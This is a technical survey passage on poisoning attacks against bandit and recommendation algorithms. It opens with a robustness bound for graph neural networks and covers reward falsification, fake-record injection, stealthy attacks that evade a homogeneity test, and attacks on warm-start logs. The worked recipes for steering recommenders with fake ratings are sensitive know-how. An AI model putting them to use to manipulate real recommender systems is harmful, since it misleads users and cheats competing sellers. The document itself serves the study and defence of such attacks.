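Here $l$ is the number of layers, $K$ the number of classes, $B$ the greatest length of a node's feature vector and $\epsilon$ the largest change the attacker can make to it. $\beta$ measures how much the layers can amplify a change, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. The bound is tighter with more training graphs and looser with larger weights, more layers or a stronger feature attack. Earlier bounds contained the factor $h\ln(lh)$, where $h$ is the network's width. This factor is about 310 for two layers of 64 units. Liang and colleagues replace it with $K$, which can be as small as 2.

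The bound is still far too loose to use as a guarantee. The $O(\cdot)$ hides a large constant, which comes from a factor of about 479 in the proof. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the added term is below 1. With two layers, two classes, $\lVert w\rVert^2=10$, no amplification, and $B+\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, that requires more than about 43,000 training graphs, while MUTAG, a common benchmark of chemical compounds, has 188.

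The added term also doesn't depend on how many edges the attacker changes. The proof uses only the fact that the normalised adjacency matrix can't lengthen a vector, which is true of every graph, so the term is the same for one false edge as for a complete rewiring. Liang and colleagues leave to future work a bound that distinguishes between the two cases.

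## Proofs that a few false rewards can steer a bandit algorithm

The first theorems about attacks on bandit algorithms showed how much an attacker can do, rather than limiting it as certificates for graph models do. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees and can alter each reward can make epsilon-greedy or UCB choose an inferior arm in nearly every round. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million roughly doubles it.

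The total change to the rewards stays small because the attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms and leaves those of the target arm alone. Once the target looks best, the algorithm rarely picks another arm, and the attacker has to falsify rewards only when it does. Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would then have to falsify the reward in nearly every round. If the best arm's mean reward is 1 higher than the target's, those changes would add up to about 10,000 over 10,000 rounds.

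### How much to subtract

Let $b$ be the target arm, and let $\Delta_a$ be the amount by which the mean reward of arm $a$ exceeds that of the target, or zero if it doesn't. An attacker who knew the true means could use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. Whenever the algorithm chooses another arm $a$, the attacker subtracts

$$\max\{\mu_a-\mu_b+\xi,\;0\},$$

where $\xi$ is a small positive margin. The algorithm then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target really is the best arm, by at least $\xi$. An algorithm with logarithmic regret tries each inferior arm only about $\ln T$ times, up to a constant, so the attack cost is logarithmic too. The better the algorithm is at finding the best arm, the sooner it settles on the wrong one.

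A real attacker doesn't know the means, so the simplest approach is to subtract the same constant from every reward of every arm except the target. This works only if the constant is larger than the largest gap $\Delta_a$. Jun and colleagues tried it with two arms whose means were 1 and 0, with the worse arm as the target. Subtracting 1.2 gave the better arm an apparent mean of −0.2, and the algorithm chose the target almost always. Subtracting 0.8 leaves an apparent mean of 0.2, which is still higher than the target's. A very large constant would be safe but would change the rewards more than necessary, especially if most arms are only slightly better than the target.

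### Keeping the averages apart

Jun and colleagues' own attack estimates the gap as it goes along. Against epsilon-greedy, whenever the algorithm tries another arm $a$, the attacker subtracts just enough from the new reward to ensure that the averages the algorithm sees satisfy

$$\hat\mu_a\le\hat\mu_b-2\beta(n_b),\qquad \beta(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of arms, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, $n_b$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the target, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, which the attacker picks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average genuine reward of every arm stays within $\beta(n)$ of its true mean in every round. The attacker needs a margin of $2\beta(n_b)$ because the target's average might currently be too high by $\beta(n_b)$ and later be too low by almost as much.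 With this margin, the target's average stays above the falsified average of arm $a$ even in that case.

Suppose the target arm has mean 0, the better arm has mean 1, the noise is 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$. For simplicity, every genuine reward equals its arm's mean. The algorithm tries the target once and then the better arm. Since $2\beta(1)=0.62$, the attacker must lower the better arm's reward from 1 to −0.62, by subtracting 1.62. By the time the algorithm tries the better arm again, it has chosen the target 100 times, and the margin $2\beta(100)$ has shrunk to 0.11. The better arm's two rewards now need to average only −0.11. Because the first is already far below that, the attacker subtracts just 0.59 from the second. The attacker has subtracted 2.21 over the two trials, or 1.11 per trial, which is the gap between the means plus the current margin.

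After the initial trials, this attack makes epsilon-greedy choose the target whenever it isn't exploring. The attacker can't prevent exploration, which happens at random whatever the rewards have been. If the exploration probability falls as $cK/t$ for some constant $c$, the algorithm explores each arm about $c\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds. Each trial costs the attacker roughly the gap, and the total is of the order of

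$$\Big(\sum_a\Delta_a\Big)\ln T+\sigma K\sqrt{\ln T},$$

apart from factors that grow even more slowly, like $\ln\ln T$. The first term is what the oracle attack would cost. The second is the price of not knowing the means, and it matters less and less as $T$ grows. The attacker doesn't need to know the exploration schedule.

### Attacking UCB

UCB gives even an arm that looks bad another trial once its exploration bonus, here $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}$, has grown enough. The attacker therefore pushes the averages further apart, by an extra amount $\Delta_0$:

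$$\hat\mu_a\le\hat\mu_b-2\beta(n_b)-\Delta_0.$$

UCB will try arm $a$ again only if the bonus makes up for at least $\Delta_0$, which requires $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}>\Delta_0$. Solving for $n_a$ and allowing for the first trials, Jun and colleagues find that UCB tries each other arm at most

$$2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T$$

times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two arms with noise 0.1, $\Delta_0=0.1$ and ten million rounds, this is $2+9\times16.1$, or about 147. UCB chooses the target in all the other rounds, at least 99.998 per cent of them.

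With a larger $\Delta_0$, the attacker falsifies fewer rewards but must change each one by more. The table shows Jun and colleagues' bounds for the same example, with a true gap of 1 and $\delta=0.05$.

| $\Delta_0$ | Most trials of the other arm | Highest attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147 | 188 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 9 |

At $\Delta_0=2.4$ the bound on the cost would rise slightly, to about 10, because there are hardly any trials left to prevent. The best $\Delta_0$ is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$, so the attacker has to know the number of rounds in advance. The cost then grows only with $\sqrt{\ln T}$, more slowly than that of the oracle attack, which makes no use of how UCB explores. If the number of rounds is unknown, Jun and colleagues suggest a $\Delta_0$ of about $\sigma$, which makes the cost grow with $\ln T$. They left open whether an attacker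 could do better.

### The simulations

Jun and colleagues illustrated both attacks with two arms and normally distributed rewards. In the epsilon-greedy test, the gap and the noise were both 0.1 and the exploration probability was $1/t$. Without the attack, the algorithm chose the target in 6 of 10,000 rounds. Under attack, it chose the target in 9,994 rounds and the better arm in the remaining 6, close to the five or so trials expected from the initial choice and random exploration.

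This run is too short for their main theorem on epsilon-greedy, which applies only from about 112,000 rounds with these settings. A looser bound in a footnote covers any number of rounds. It allows about 21 exploratory trials of the better arm, and the result is well within that limit. In longer runs of 100,000 rounds, the attack cost grew in proportion to $\ln t$, and faster when the gap was larger, as predicted.

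Against UCB, the attack made the algorithm choose the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds, compared with 156 choices of the target without an attack. The 2 can't be compared directly with the bound of 147, because Jun and colleagues don't state the gap, the noise or $\Delta_0$ for this run. With noise and $\Delta_0$ both at 0.1, as in the example for that bound, UCB would return to the better arm until it had tried it about 140 times, because its bonus would keep exceeding the false gap. The bound is therefore close to what the attack would produce in that example, and the run must have used less noise or a larger $\Delta_0$.

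The proofs require rewards that can take any value, and these simulations use such rewards. On a news site, however, a reward is a click or no click, so a falsified average cannot fall below zero. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) also object that nobody could overwrite the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers, so they study attackers who add fake records instead.

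### When the attacker doesn't know the algorithm

Jun and colleagues tailored each attack to one algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proposed an attack called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation), which doesn't require the attacker to know which algorithm is in use. The attacker keeps a private record of the genuine rewards. When the algorithm chooses another arm $a$, the attacker subtracts

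$$\max\big\{\hat\mu^0_a-\hat\mu^0_b+\beta(n_a)+\beta(n_b),\;0\big\},$$

where $\hat\mu^0$ is an average of genuine rewards. This is a cautious estimate of the gap, and with high probability it is never too small. ACE is therefore a constant attack whose constant improves with experience. In the example with a gap of 1 and noise of 0.1, the attacker would subtract about 1.62 after one trial of each arm, but only 1.06 after 100 trials of the better arm and 10,000 of the target.

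Liu and Shroff prove that the ACE attack succeeds against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, and that the total change it makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They present this as the first result showing that no good bandit algorithm is immune to such an attacker. The result doesn't rule out algorithms that tolerate limited tampering but have higher regret, such as those that Wang, Liu and colleagues design in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*.

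The logarithmic attack cost is also less certain than the theorem suggests. Researchers normally prove logarithmic regret for arms with fixed means, and so a fixed gap between them. Under ACE, the safety margins shrink as the algorithm gathers more trials, so the better arm's falsified rewards move closer to the target's. An algorithm like UCB may then keep returning to the better arm. The attacker could prevent this by subtracting a further fixed amount $\xi$ each time, as in the oracle attack.

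The simulations fit this explanation. Over 100,000 rounds with two arms, ACE altered the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack when the victim was epsilon-greedy, but by much more when it was UCB. Liu and Shroff attribute the large total against UCB to the algorithm's continued exploration of arms that look inferior.

### Falsifying a day's records at once

Many sites update their algorithm in batches rather than after every click. Liu and Shroff consider a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who gains access to the stored records just before the update can see all of them before deciding what to change. The attacker then looks for the smallest changes that will make the algorithm choose the target.

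For epsilon-greedy, if $\alpha_t$ is the amount subtracted from the reward in record $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_t\alpha_t^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\mu_b\ge\hat\mu_a+\xi\;\text{ for every other arm }a,$$

where the averages are those after the changes. The objective is quadratic and every constraint is linear, so standard software finds the best attack quickly. For UCB, the attacker adds the exploration bonus to each average, which changes nothing essential because the bonuses depend only on how often the algorithm chose each arm.

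The best attack can look very different from the online one. If 996 of 1,000 records are for a popular arm with an average reward of 0.6, and the other four are for the target with an average of 0.1, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.5. The best way is to lower each of the popular arm's rewards by 0.002 and raise each of the target's by 0.498. Such large increases are practical here because the target has only four records, whereas in an online attack the algorithm goes on choosing the target and the attacker would have to keep raising its rewards.

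Thompson sampling needs a different constraint because its choices are random. For each arm, it draws a value from a normal distribution that is centred on the arm's average reward and narrows as it tries the arm more often. It then chooses the arm with the highest draw. The attacker wants the probability of choosing any arm other than the target to be at most $\delta$. This probability is hard to compute exactly, so Liu and Shroff add up the probabilities that each other arm's draw beats the target's. The sum is never smaller than the true probability, so keeping it at or below $\delta$ is enough. This constraint also makes the problem convex, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Because the constraint is stricter than necessary, the attack may change the rewards more than it needs to.

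Liu and Shroff simulated 1,000 attacks on each algorithm, with five arms and 1,000 records, and all the attacks succeeded. They measured the size of each attack by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared changes by the square root of the sum of the squared original rewards. The ratio was less than 10 per cent for epsilon-greedy, 2 per cent for UCB and 5 per cent for Thompson sampling. The ratio can be small even when some of the changes are large. In the example with four target records, it would be about 5 per cent, although the attacker has changed those four rewards drastically.

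The attack also guarantees only the algorithm's next choice. If the site shows the target until the following night, it collects many genuine, low rewards for that target, and the attacker would have to repeat the attack before the next update.

### The cheapest possible attack

Zuo (2020) proved in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* that an attacker can steer UCB without knowing the number of rounds $T$, with total changes to the rewards that grow with $\sqrt{\ln T}$. The paper also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with substantially smaller changes. These results answered the question that Jun and colleagues had left open.

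A short argument in the first version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), explains the square root. Suppose UCB has tried a better arm $n$ times by the end. To stop further trials, the attacker must have lowered its average by the gap plus the bonus, and lowering an average of $n$ rewards by a given amount costs $n$ times that amount. The total is about

$$n\left(\Delta_a+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right)=n\Delta_a+3\sigma\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

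Both terms increase with $n$, so the attacker does best to lower the arm's reward so much on the first pull that UCB never pulls it again. With $n=1$, the attack cost is $\Delta_a+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$.

If $T$ is unknown, the attacker can't tell how large the first alteration must be. Zuo's solution is a margin that grows exponentially with the number of trials:

$$\hat\mu_a\le\hat\mu_b-2\beta(n_b)-3\sigma e^{n_a}.$$

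The bonus grows like $\sqrt{\ln t}$, so $e^{n_a}$ exceeds it after $\tfrac12\ln\ln t$ trials of arm $a$. Rounded up, this is 2 trials for a million rounds, and it doesn't reach 3 until about round $5\times10^{23}$. In Zuo's simulations of a million rounds, neither UCB nor Thompson sampling tried the better arm more than twice.

The same kind of margin lets an attacker steer Thompson sampling, because an arm with a low average reward is very unlikely to produce the highest sample. The table shows how much the attacker changes the rewards with two arms over a million rounds.

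| Noise | Gap | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The gap hardly affects the new attack, since the attacker has to cancel it only once or twice. Noise matters more for UCB, whose bonus is proportional to $\sigma$. The version of Thompson sampling in these tests draws its values with the same spread regardless of the noise, so the attacker has to change the rewards by a fairly large total amount even when they contain almost no noise.

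The comparison somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage. Zuo doesn't give the $\Delta_0$ used for the older attack, but the total changes it made to rewards match what its bound would give for $\Delta_0=\sigma$. For noise of 0.1 and a gap of 1, the older attack changed rewards by a total of 129.4 and Zuo's by 2.4. An attacker who knew that there would be a million rounds could have chosen $\Delta_0=1.2$ in the older attack and kept the total to at most about 9. Zuo's main advance is to make such low totals possible without knowing the number of rounds.

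The lower bounds limit how small an attacker's total change to the rewards can be. For UCB with two arms, an attack that changes the rewards by less than about $\Delta_a+0.22\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$ in total will fail, and with probability 0.9 the algorithm will choose the better arm in more than one round in 26. Zuo proves a similar bound for Thompson sampling. These bounds grow with $T$ at the same rate as the totals the attacks use, apart from a factor like $\ln\ln T$, but they are smaller. For a gap and noise of 1 and a million rounds, the formula for UCB gives at most 1.8, while Zuo's attack changed the rewards by a total of 15.9. The proof also requires $T$ to exceed an unspecified constant.

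Epsilon-greedy is harder to attack in the long run. If the algorithm explores each arm with probability $c/t$ and the attacker changes the rewards by no more than $c\,\Delta_a\ln T/6$ in total, then with probability 0.8 the attack fails and the algorithm chooses the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds. Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy is therefore close to the best possible. Epsilon-greedy keeps exploring at random however bad an arm looks, so the attacker has to keep cancelling new genuine rewards. UCB and Thompson sampling use past rewards to decide which arms to explore, so an attacker who has lowered an arm's average enough can stop them from returning to it.

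### Checking whether an arm's rewards agree with each other

A large early alteration reduces the total change the attacker must make to the rewards, but it can be detected. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes that the learner test whether all of an arm's rewards could have come from one distribution (a test of homogeneity). After every trial, the learner draws an interval extending $\beta(n)$ on either side of the arm's current average. If there has been no attack, the true mean should lie in all of these intervals. The learner raises an alarm as soon as some arm's intervals have no point in common. With the $\beta$ defined above, the chance of any false alarm during the whole run is at most $\delta$.

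In the example with a gap of 1 and noise of 0.1, Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB fails this test after two rewards from the better arm. The attacker doesn't alter the first reward, so the first interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.31. If $\Delta_0=0.1$, the attacker then lowers the average of the first two rewards to −0.72, so the second interval runs from −0.98 to −0.47 and doesn't overlap the first.

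The test therefore limits how far an attacker can move an average after the first reward, $r_1$. As trials accumulate, $\beta(n)$ shrinks towards zero, and an average that doesn't trigger the alarm can't fall much below $r_1-\beta(1)$. If this limit is above the target's mean, the arm will keep looking better than the target. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this case, no undetected attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy is likely to succeed if the total amount by which it changes the rewards grows more slowly than $T$.

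A stealthy attack exists if $r_1$ is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's mean. Wang and colleagues' version makes an exception for the first arm the algorithm tries.

- For every other non-target arm, the attacker lowers the first reward far below $r_1$ and subtracts the same amount from all later rewards of that arm. A constant shift leaves the rewards consistent with each other.
- For the first arm, the attacker lowers the average only as far as the test permits.

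Whether this works depends on both luck and the gap. With two arms, noise of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is 0.31. If the rewards are normally distributed, $r_1$ is low enough 87 per cent of the time when the first arm's mean is 0.2 above the target's, but only 3 per cent of the time when it is 0.5 above. A stealthy attacker could promote an arm slightly worse than the first, but hardly ever one much worse.

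Success also becomes expensive near the limit. The bound on how often UCB tries the first arm contains the term

$$\frac{9\sigma^2\ln T}{\big(\beta(1)-(r_1-\mu_b)\big)^2}.$$

Over ten million rounds this is about 115 if $r_1$ is 0.2 above the target's mean, but about 9,400 if it is 0.3 above.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability, usually before UCB had chosen the target arm many times. It did not detect the stealthy attack.

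The protection depends on the attacker leaving the first arm's first reward alone, or at least not knowing how far to lower it. An attacker who knew a safe upper limit on the gap could subtract that amount from the first reward onwards, as the stealthy attack does with the other arms, and the test would detect nothing. The protection also depends on the order of the first trials. Zuo assumes for convenience that the algorithm tries the target first. In that case, an attacker who knew the number of rounds could lower the first reward of every other arm so far that UCB never returned to that arm. The test would then have only one reward per arm and nothing to compare it with.

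Wang and colleagues also construct learning algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always works, whatever the first reward. These algorithms have low regret without an attack, but they choose arms in special ways that the attack exploits, so the result has little bearing on algorithms in common use. For a class of less random algorithms that includes UCB, they prove that large first rewards again prevent stealthy attacks.

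An alarm doesn't tell the learner which rewards are false. Wang and colleagues mention restarting the estimates as one response but don't settle how the learner should respond. The test assumes that each arm's genuine mean never changes. Interest in a news article usually fades within days, so on a real site the alarm could go off without an attack.

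## Proofs for other learners and for restricted attackers

UCB and epsilon-greedy keep a separate average for each arm, so an attacker can lower one arm's rewards without affecting the others. Other bandit algorithms predict rewards from features of the reader or the article, and a few of the problems they face can't be attacked without large total changes to the rewards. The attackers in the earlier proofs were also unusually powerful, since they could read every reward and replace it with any number. Weaker attackers can often still succeed, but they may have to change the rewards by much more in total.

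### Bandits that know something about the reader

A contextual bandit algorithm receives a vector of facts about each reader, called the context, before it chooses an article. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies the linear case, where the mean reward of arm $a$ for a reader with context $x_t$ is $x_t^\top\theta_a$, and each arm has its own unknown vector $\theta_a$. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, estimates $\theta_a$ by regression on arm $a$'s past rewards. It then chooses the arm with the highest sum of predicted reward and exploration bonus. The bonus is large if the algorithm has rarely tried the arm on similar readers.

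In their reward attack, the attacker replaces every reward of a non-target arm with random noise whose mean is zero. All the genuine means are above zero, so the target now looks best for every reader. As in the oracle attack, any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ then chooses the target in almost every round. Against LinUCB, the number of rounds in which the attacker must change a reward grows at most as $(\ln T)^2$.

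The proof requires the false rewards to have the same distribution throughout. Garcelon and colleagues point out that Liu and Shroff's attack, ACE, lacks this property because its corrections change over time. A fixed distribution also makes the attack hard to detect. The homogeneity test described in the previous section would not detect it, because each arm's rewards are consistent from the first round. A learner with older data on each arm could still notice that the new averages are lower.

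Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't change rewards but can alter the context before LinUCB receives it. The reward still depends on the genuine context. Whenever LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm $a$, the attacker multiplies the context by a large number $\alpha$. LinUCB then associates an ordinary reward with a very long vector, so its estimate of $\theta_a$ shrinks towards $\theta_a/\alpha$.

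Suppose the attacker knows that every reader has at least a 0.05 probability of clicking on the target article, and sets $\alpha=2/0.05=40$. If a reader has a 0.08 probability of clicking on a rival article, LinUCB eventually predicts 0.08/40, or 0.002. Lengthening the context multiplies every prediction and every bonus by the same number, so it doesn't change which arm LinUCB chooses, and the attacker never lowers the estimate for the target by accident. But the attacker has to know the algorithm well enough to predict its choices, and a context 40 times its normal length may exceed the permitted range. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the total change to the contexts grows logarithmically if all genuine contexts are short enough to stay within that range after the multiplication.

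The attacker may have access to only one reader, for instance through malware that rewrites the browsing history on that person's computer. Garcelon and colleagues give conditions under which such an attacker can control most of what LinUCB recommends to that reader.

### When all arms share one set of parameters

In a linear stochastic bandit, each arm $a$ has a known feature vector $x_a$, such as the topics of an article. Its mean reward is $x_a^\top\theta^*$, where the unknown vector $\theta^*$ is the same for all arms, so a click on one article changes the predictions for others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) prove in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that this link between arms sometimes makes it impossible for an attack to succeed with only a small total change to the rewards.

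As in the earlier attacks, an attacker who wants a low cost must leave the rewards of the target arm $b$ alone. The other arms' false rewards must also fit a linear model that agrees with the target's genuine rewards. The attacker therefore needs a false parameter vector $\tilde\theta$ that satisfies

$$x_b^\top\tilde\theta=x_b^\top\theta^*,\qquad x_a^\top\tilde\theta<x_b^\top\tilde\theta\;\text{ for every other arm }a,\qquad \lVert\tilde\theta\rVert\le1.$$

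The last condition also applies to the genuine vector and keeps the false rewards on the same scale. Wang and colleagues prove that a problem is attackable if and only if such a vector exists. A problem is attackable if, for every algorithm with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear cost makes the algorithm choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Their example has three arms in two dimensions, with $\theta^*=(1,1)$ and the arm $(0,1)$ as the target. The table shows the mean rewards under the genuine parameters and three false ones. (The vectors are longer than the theorem allows, but dividing them all by ten changes nothing essential.)

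| Parameters | Target $(0,1)$ | Arm $(1,2)$ | Arm $(-1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, genuine | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $(-2,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $(0,-0.1)$ | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Keeping the target's reward at 1 fixes the second parameter at 1. The rewards of the other two arms then add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. The attacker can lower both below the target's only by making the second parameter negative, as in the last row, but this also lowers the target's reward from 1 to −0.1. The attacker would have to subtract 1.1 from the reward in nearly every round, so the total change to the rewards would be proportional to $T$.

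Without the arm $(-1,2)$, the parameters $(-2,1)$ would work and the attack would require little change to the rewards. Each additional arm adds a condition, so adding arms can make a problem harder to attack but never easier. In an ordinary bandit problem, the arms' vectors are at right angles to each other, so the attacker can lower each reward separately. Wang and colleagues conclude that such problems are always attackable, which agrees with the results for UCB and epsilon-greedy. The attacker can also lower each arm's reward separately in Garcelon and colleagues' setting, because every arm there has its own parameters.

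If no suitable $\tilde\theta$ exists, at least one algorithm with sublinear regret is safe, but others may not be. The proof shows that ordinary LinUCB is safe. If it chose the target in nearly every round, the genuine rewards would outweigh any sublinear amount of tampering and determine its estimate in the target's direction. In the example, it would then predict a reward of at least 2 for one of the other arms and choose that arm instead.

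An attacker who doesn't know $\theta^*$ can attack in two stages. In the first, the attacker falsifies all rewards so that the target looks best, and privately records the target's genuine rewards. The attacker then uses these records to judge whether the problem is attackable and to choose $\tilde\theta$ for the second stage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total change to the rewards is of order $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and $T^{4/5}$ against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm that tolerates limited corruption. Over a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants. Against ordinary UCB, the total change grew only with $\ln T$ or its square root.

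The attack on LinUCB also includes one very large false reward, because the attacker corrects all the target's earlier false rewards at once at the start of the second stage. If LinUCB chose the target 1,000 times in the first stage and each false reward was 0.5 too high, the correction is −500. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a homogeneity test could detect the change between the stages.

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 30 arms in ten dimensions over 10,000 rounds, and the attacks steered both algorithms to the target. But the team drew new problems at random until they found attackable ones, so the results don't show how common unattackable problems are.

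### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that an attacker can also steer algorithms built for adversarial bandits, where rewards can follow any pattern. They assume that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are fixed in advance, and that the algorithm's regret is at most $MT^\alpha$, where $M$ is a constant and $1/2 \le \alpha < 1$. Regret here is the total reward of the best single arm minus that of the algorithm. The classic algorithm Exp3 achieves $\alpha=1/2$.

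Low regret doesn't guarantee that the algorithm avoids a particular arm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.001 and another always gives 0. An algorithm that chooses the second arm in all of a million rounds has a regret of only 1,000, or $\sqrt T$, which is within the usual guarantee. If two products are equally popular, showing only one of them causes no regret but greatly benefits its seller.

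If the target arm's reward is always at least $\rho$, the attacker sets the reward of every other arm to 0. The algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so it behaves exactly as if these were the genuine rewards. Each time it chooses another arm, its regret now grows by at least $\rho$, so it can do this at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ times. A lower regret bound therefore means that the attacker has to change fewer rewards. For Exp3 with $M=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the limit is 10,000 choices of other arms in a million rounds.

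This fails if the target sometimes pays 0, because the attacker can't lower the others any further. The attacker then also has to raise the target's reward. In round $t$, they make sure that it is at least $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, a minimum that shrinks over time. These increases add up to about $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$. The smallest lead that the target has over the other arms is $T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, so an algorithm with regret $T^\alpha$ can choose another arm about $T^{1-\epsilon}$ times. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the first number larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is $\epsilon=(1-\alpha)/2$, where both are of the order of

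$$T^{(1+\alpha)/2}.$$

For Exp3 this is $T^{3/4}$, or about 3 per cent of a million rounds if the constants are ignored. The attacker must know the regret rate $\alpha$ but not the algorithm. Ma and Zhou also prove that no attack designed without knowledge of the algorithm can achieve a cost of lower order. Their attack was effective in experiments on Exp3 and on a corruption-robust version of it.

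### Fake records within the permitted range

In Zeng and colleagues' model, the attacker leaves genuine rewards unchanged and adds fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the permitted range. The attacker can add records for any arm, not only the one the algorithm has just chosen. The algorithm treats them as genuine, so each one changes the arm's average reward, increases the arm's count and advances the round number. The main measure of the attacker's effort here is the number of fake records.

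Against UCB, the attacker first waits until a rival arm has enough records to make its exploration bonus small. The attacker then adds rewards of zero until the arm's average satisfies

$$\hat\mu_a\le\hat\mu_b-2\beta(n_b)-3\sigma\delta_0,$$

which is Jun and colleagues' condition with $\Delta_0=3\sigma\delta_0$. With high probability, UCB's bonus for the arm doesn't make up for this gap before round $e^{n_a\delta_0^2}$. An arm with $\ln T/\delta_0^2$ records is therefore out of the running until the end. For a million rounds and $\delta_0=0.2$, that is 346 records.

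The number of fake records depends on how low the arm's average has to go. If 346 genuine records average 0.7, the attacker needs about 2,080 zeros to lower the average to 0.1 and about 23,900 to lower it to 0.01. The right side of the condition must also be above zero, since no average can be negative. If the target's mean reward $\mu_b$ is low, the attacker has to choose a smaller $\delta_0$ and wait longer. With noise $\sigma = 0.5$ and a target mean of 0.1, every other arm needs at least $9\sigma^2\ln T/\mu_b^2$ records, or about 3,100.

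Zeng and colleagues' theorem makes a much stronger assumption than this. With ten arms and the settings of their experiment, the lowest permitted reward would have to be 5.7 below the target's mean, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. They note that a weaker condition at the moment of injection is enough in practice, and their experiment must rely on that weaker condition.

That experiment used ten films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the least popular of the ten as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68 per cent of the time. Once another film had received its first fake records, UCB never chose it again. When the attacker added the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02 per cent of the time, probably because a popular film is much harder to push down once it has collected many genuine ratings.

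A sudden batch of bad reviews might look suspicious, so Zeng and colleagues also designed a version that adds at most a fixed number of them at a time, with waiting periods in between. This version worked equally well with batches of ten. Similar attacks work on Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. All of them assume that genuine feedback arrives only for the arm the algorithm chooses. On a real restaurant site, customers also rate places the site didn't recommend, and these ratings dilute the fake ones. If these genuine ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fake records proportional to $T$.

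The attackers discussed so far, whether they add records or rewrite rewards, can observe the algorithm's choices. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) developed the first attack that works without this information. They give a condition that identifies vulnerable algorithms, including UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, and show that a sublinear amount of corruption is enough to make these algorithms choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker intervenes in phases fixed in advance and keeps the rewards within their permitted range. Against UCB, when the target's mean reward $\mu_b$ is close to zero, the lowest possible reward, the total corruption is of the order of $K\ln T/\mu_b^2$, which grows without limit as $\mu_b$ approaches zero.

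### Fake records before the algorithm starts

Operators often start a bandit algorithm with a log of records from an earlier period, which is called a warm start. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add fake records to this log but has no access once the algorithm is running. The attacker sees the genuine log and knows the algorithm and the total number of records $T$, including those in the log. The attack cost is again the number of fake records. The attacker can suppress the other arms with bad ratings or promote the target with good ones, as a seller does by buying favourable reviews.

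When rewards range from 0 to 1, the hardest target is an arm whose genuine rewards are almost always 0. To make UCB choose this arm in every round after the start, the attacker needs two kinds of fake record.

The attacker promotes the target by adding fake records with a reward of 1. The target later receives about $T$ genuine rewards near zero, which lower its average, so the attacker needs about $T\rho$ fake records to keep that average at least $\rho$ until the end.

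To suppress a rival arm, the attacker adds records with a reward of zero. Even an arm with an average of zero has an exploration bonus, which must not exceed $\rho$. Solving $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T/n}\le\rho$ gives $n\ge9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ records for each of the $K-1$ other arms. The total is about

$$C(\rho)=T\rho+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

A larger lift $\rho$ makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. Setting the derivative to zero gives

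$$T=\frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\left(\frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

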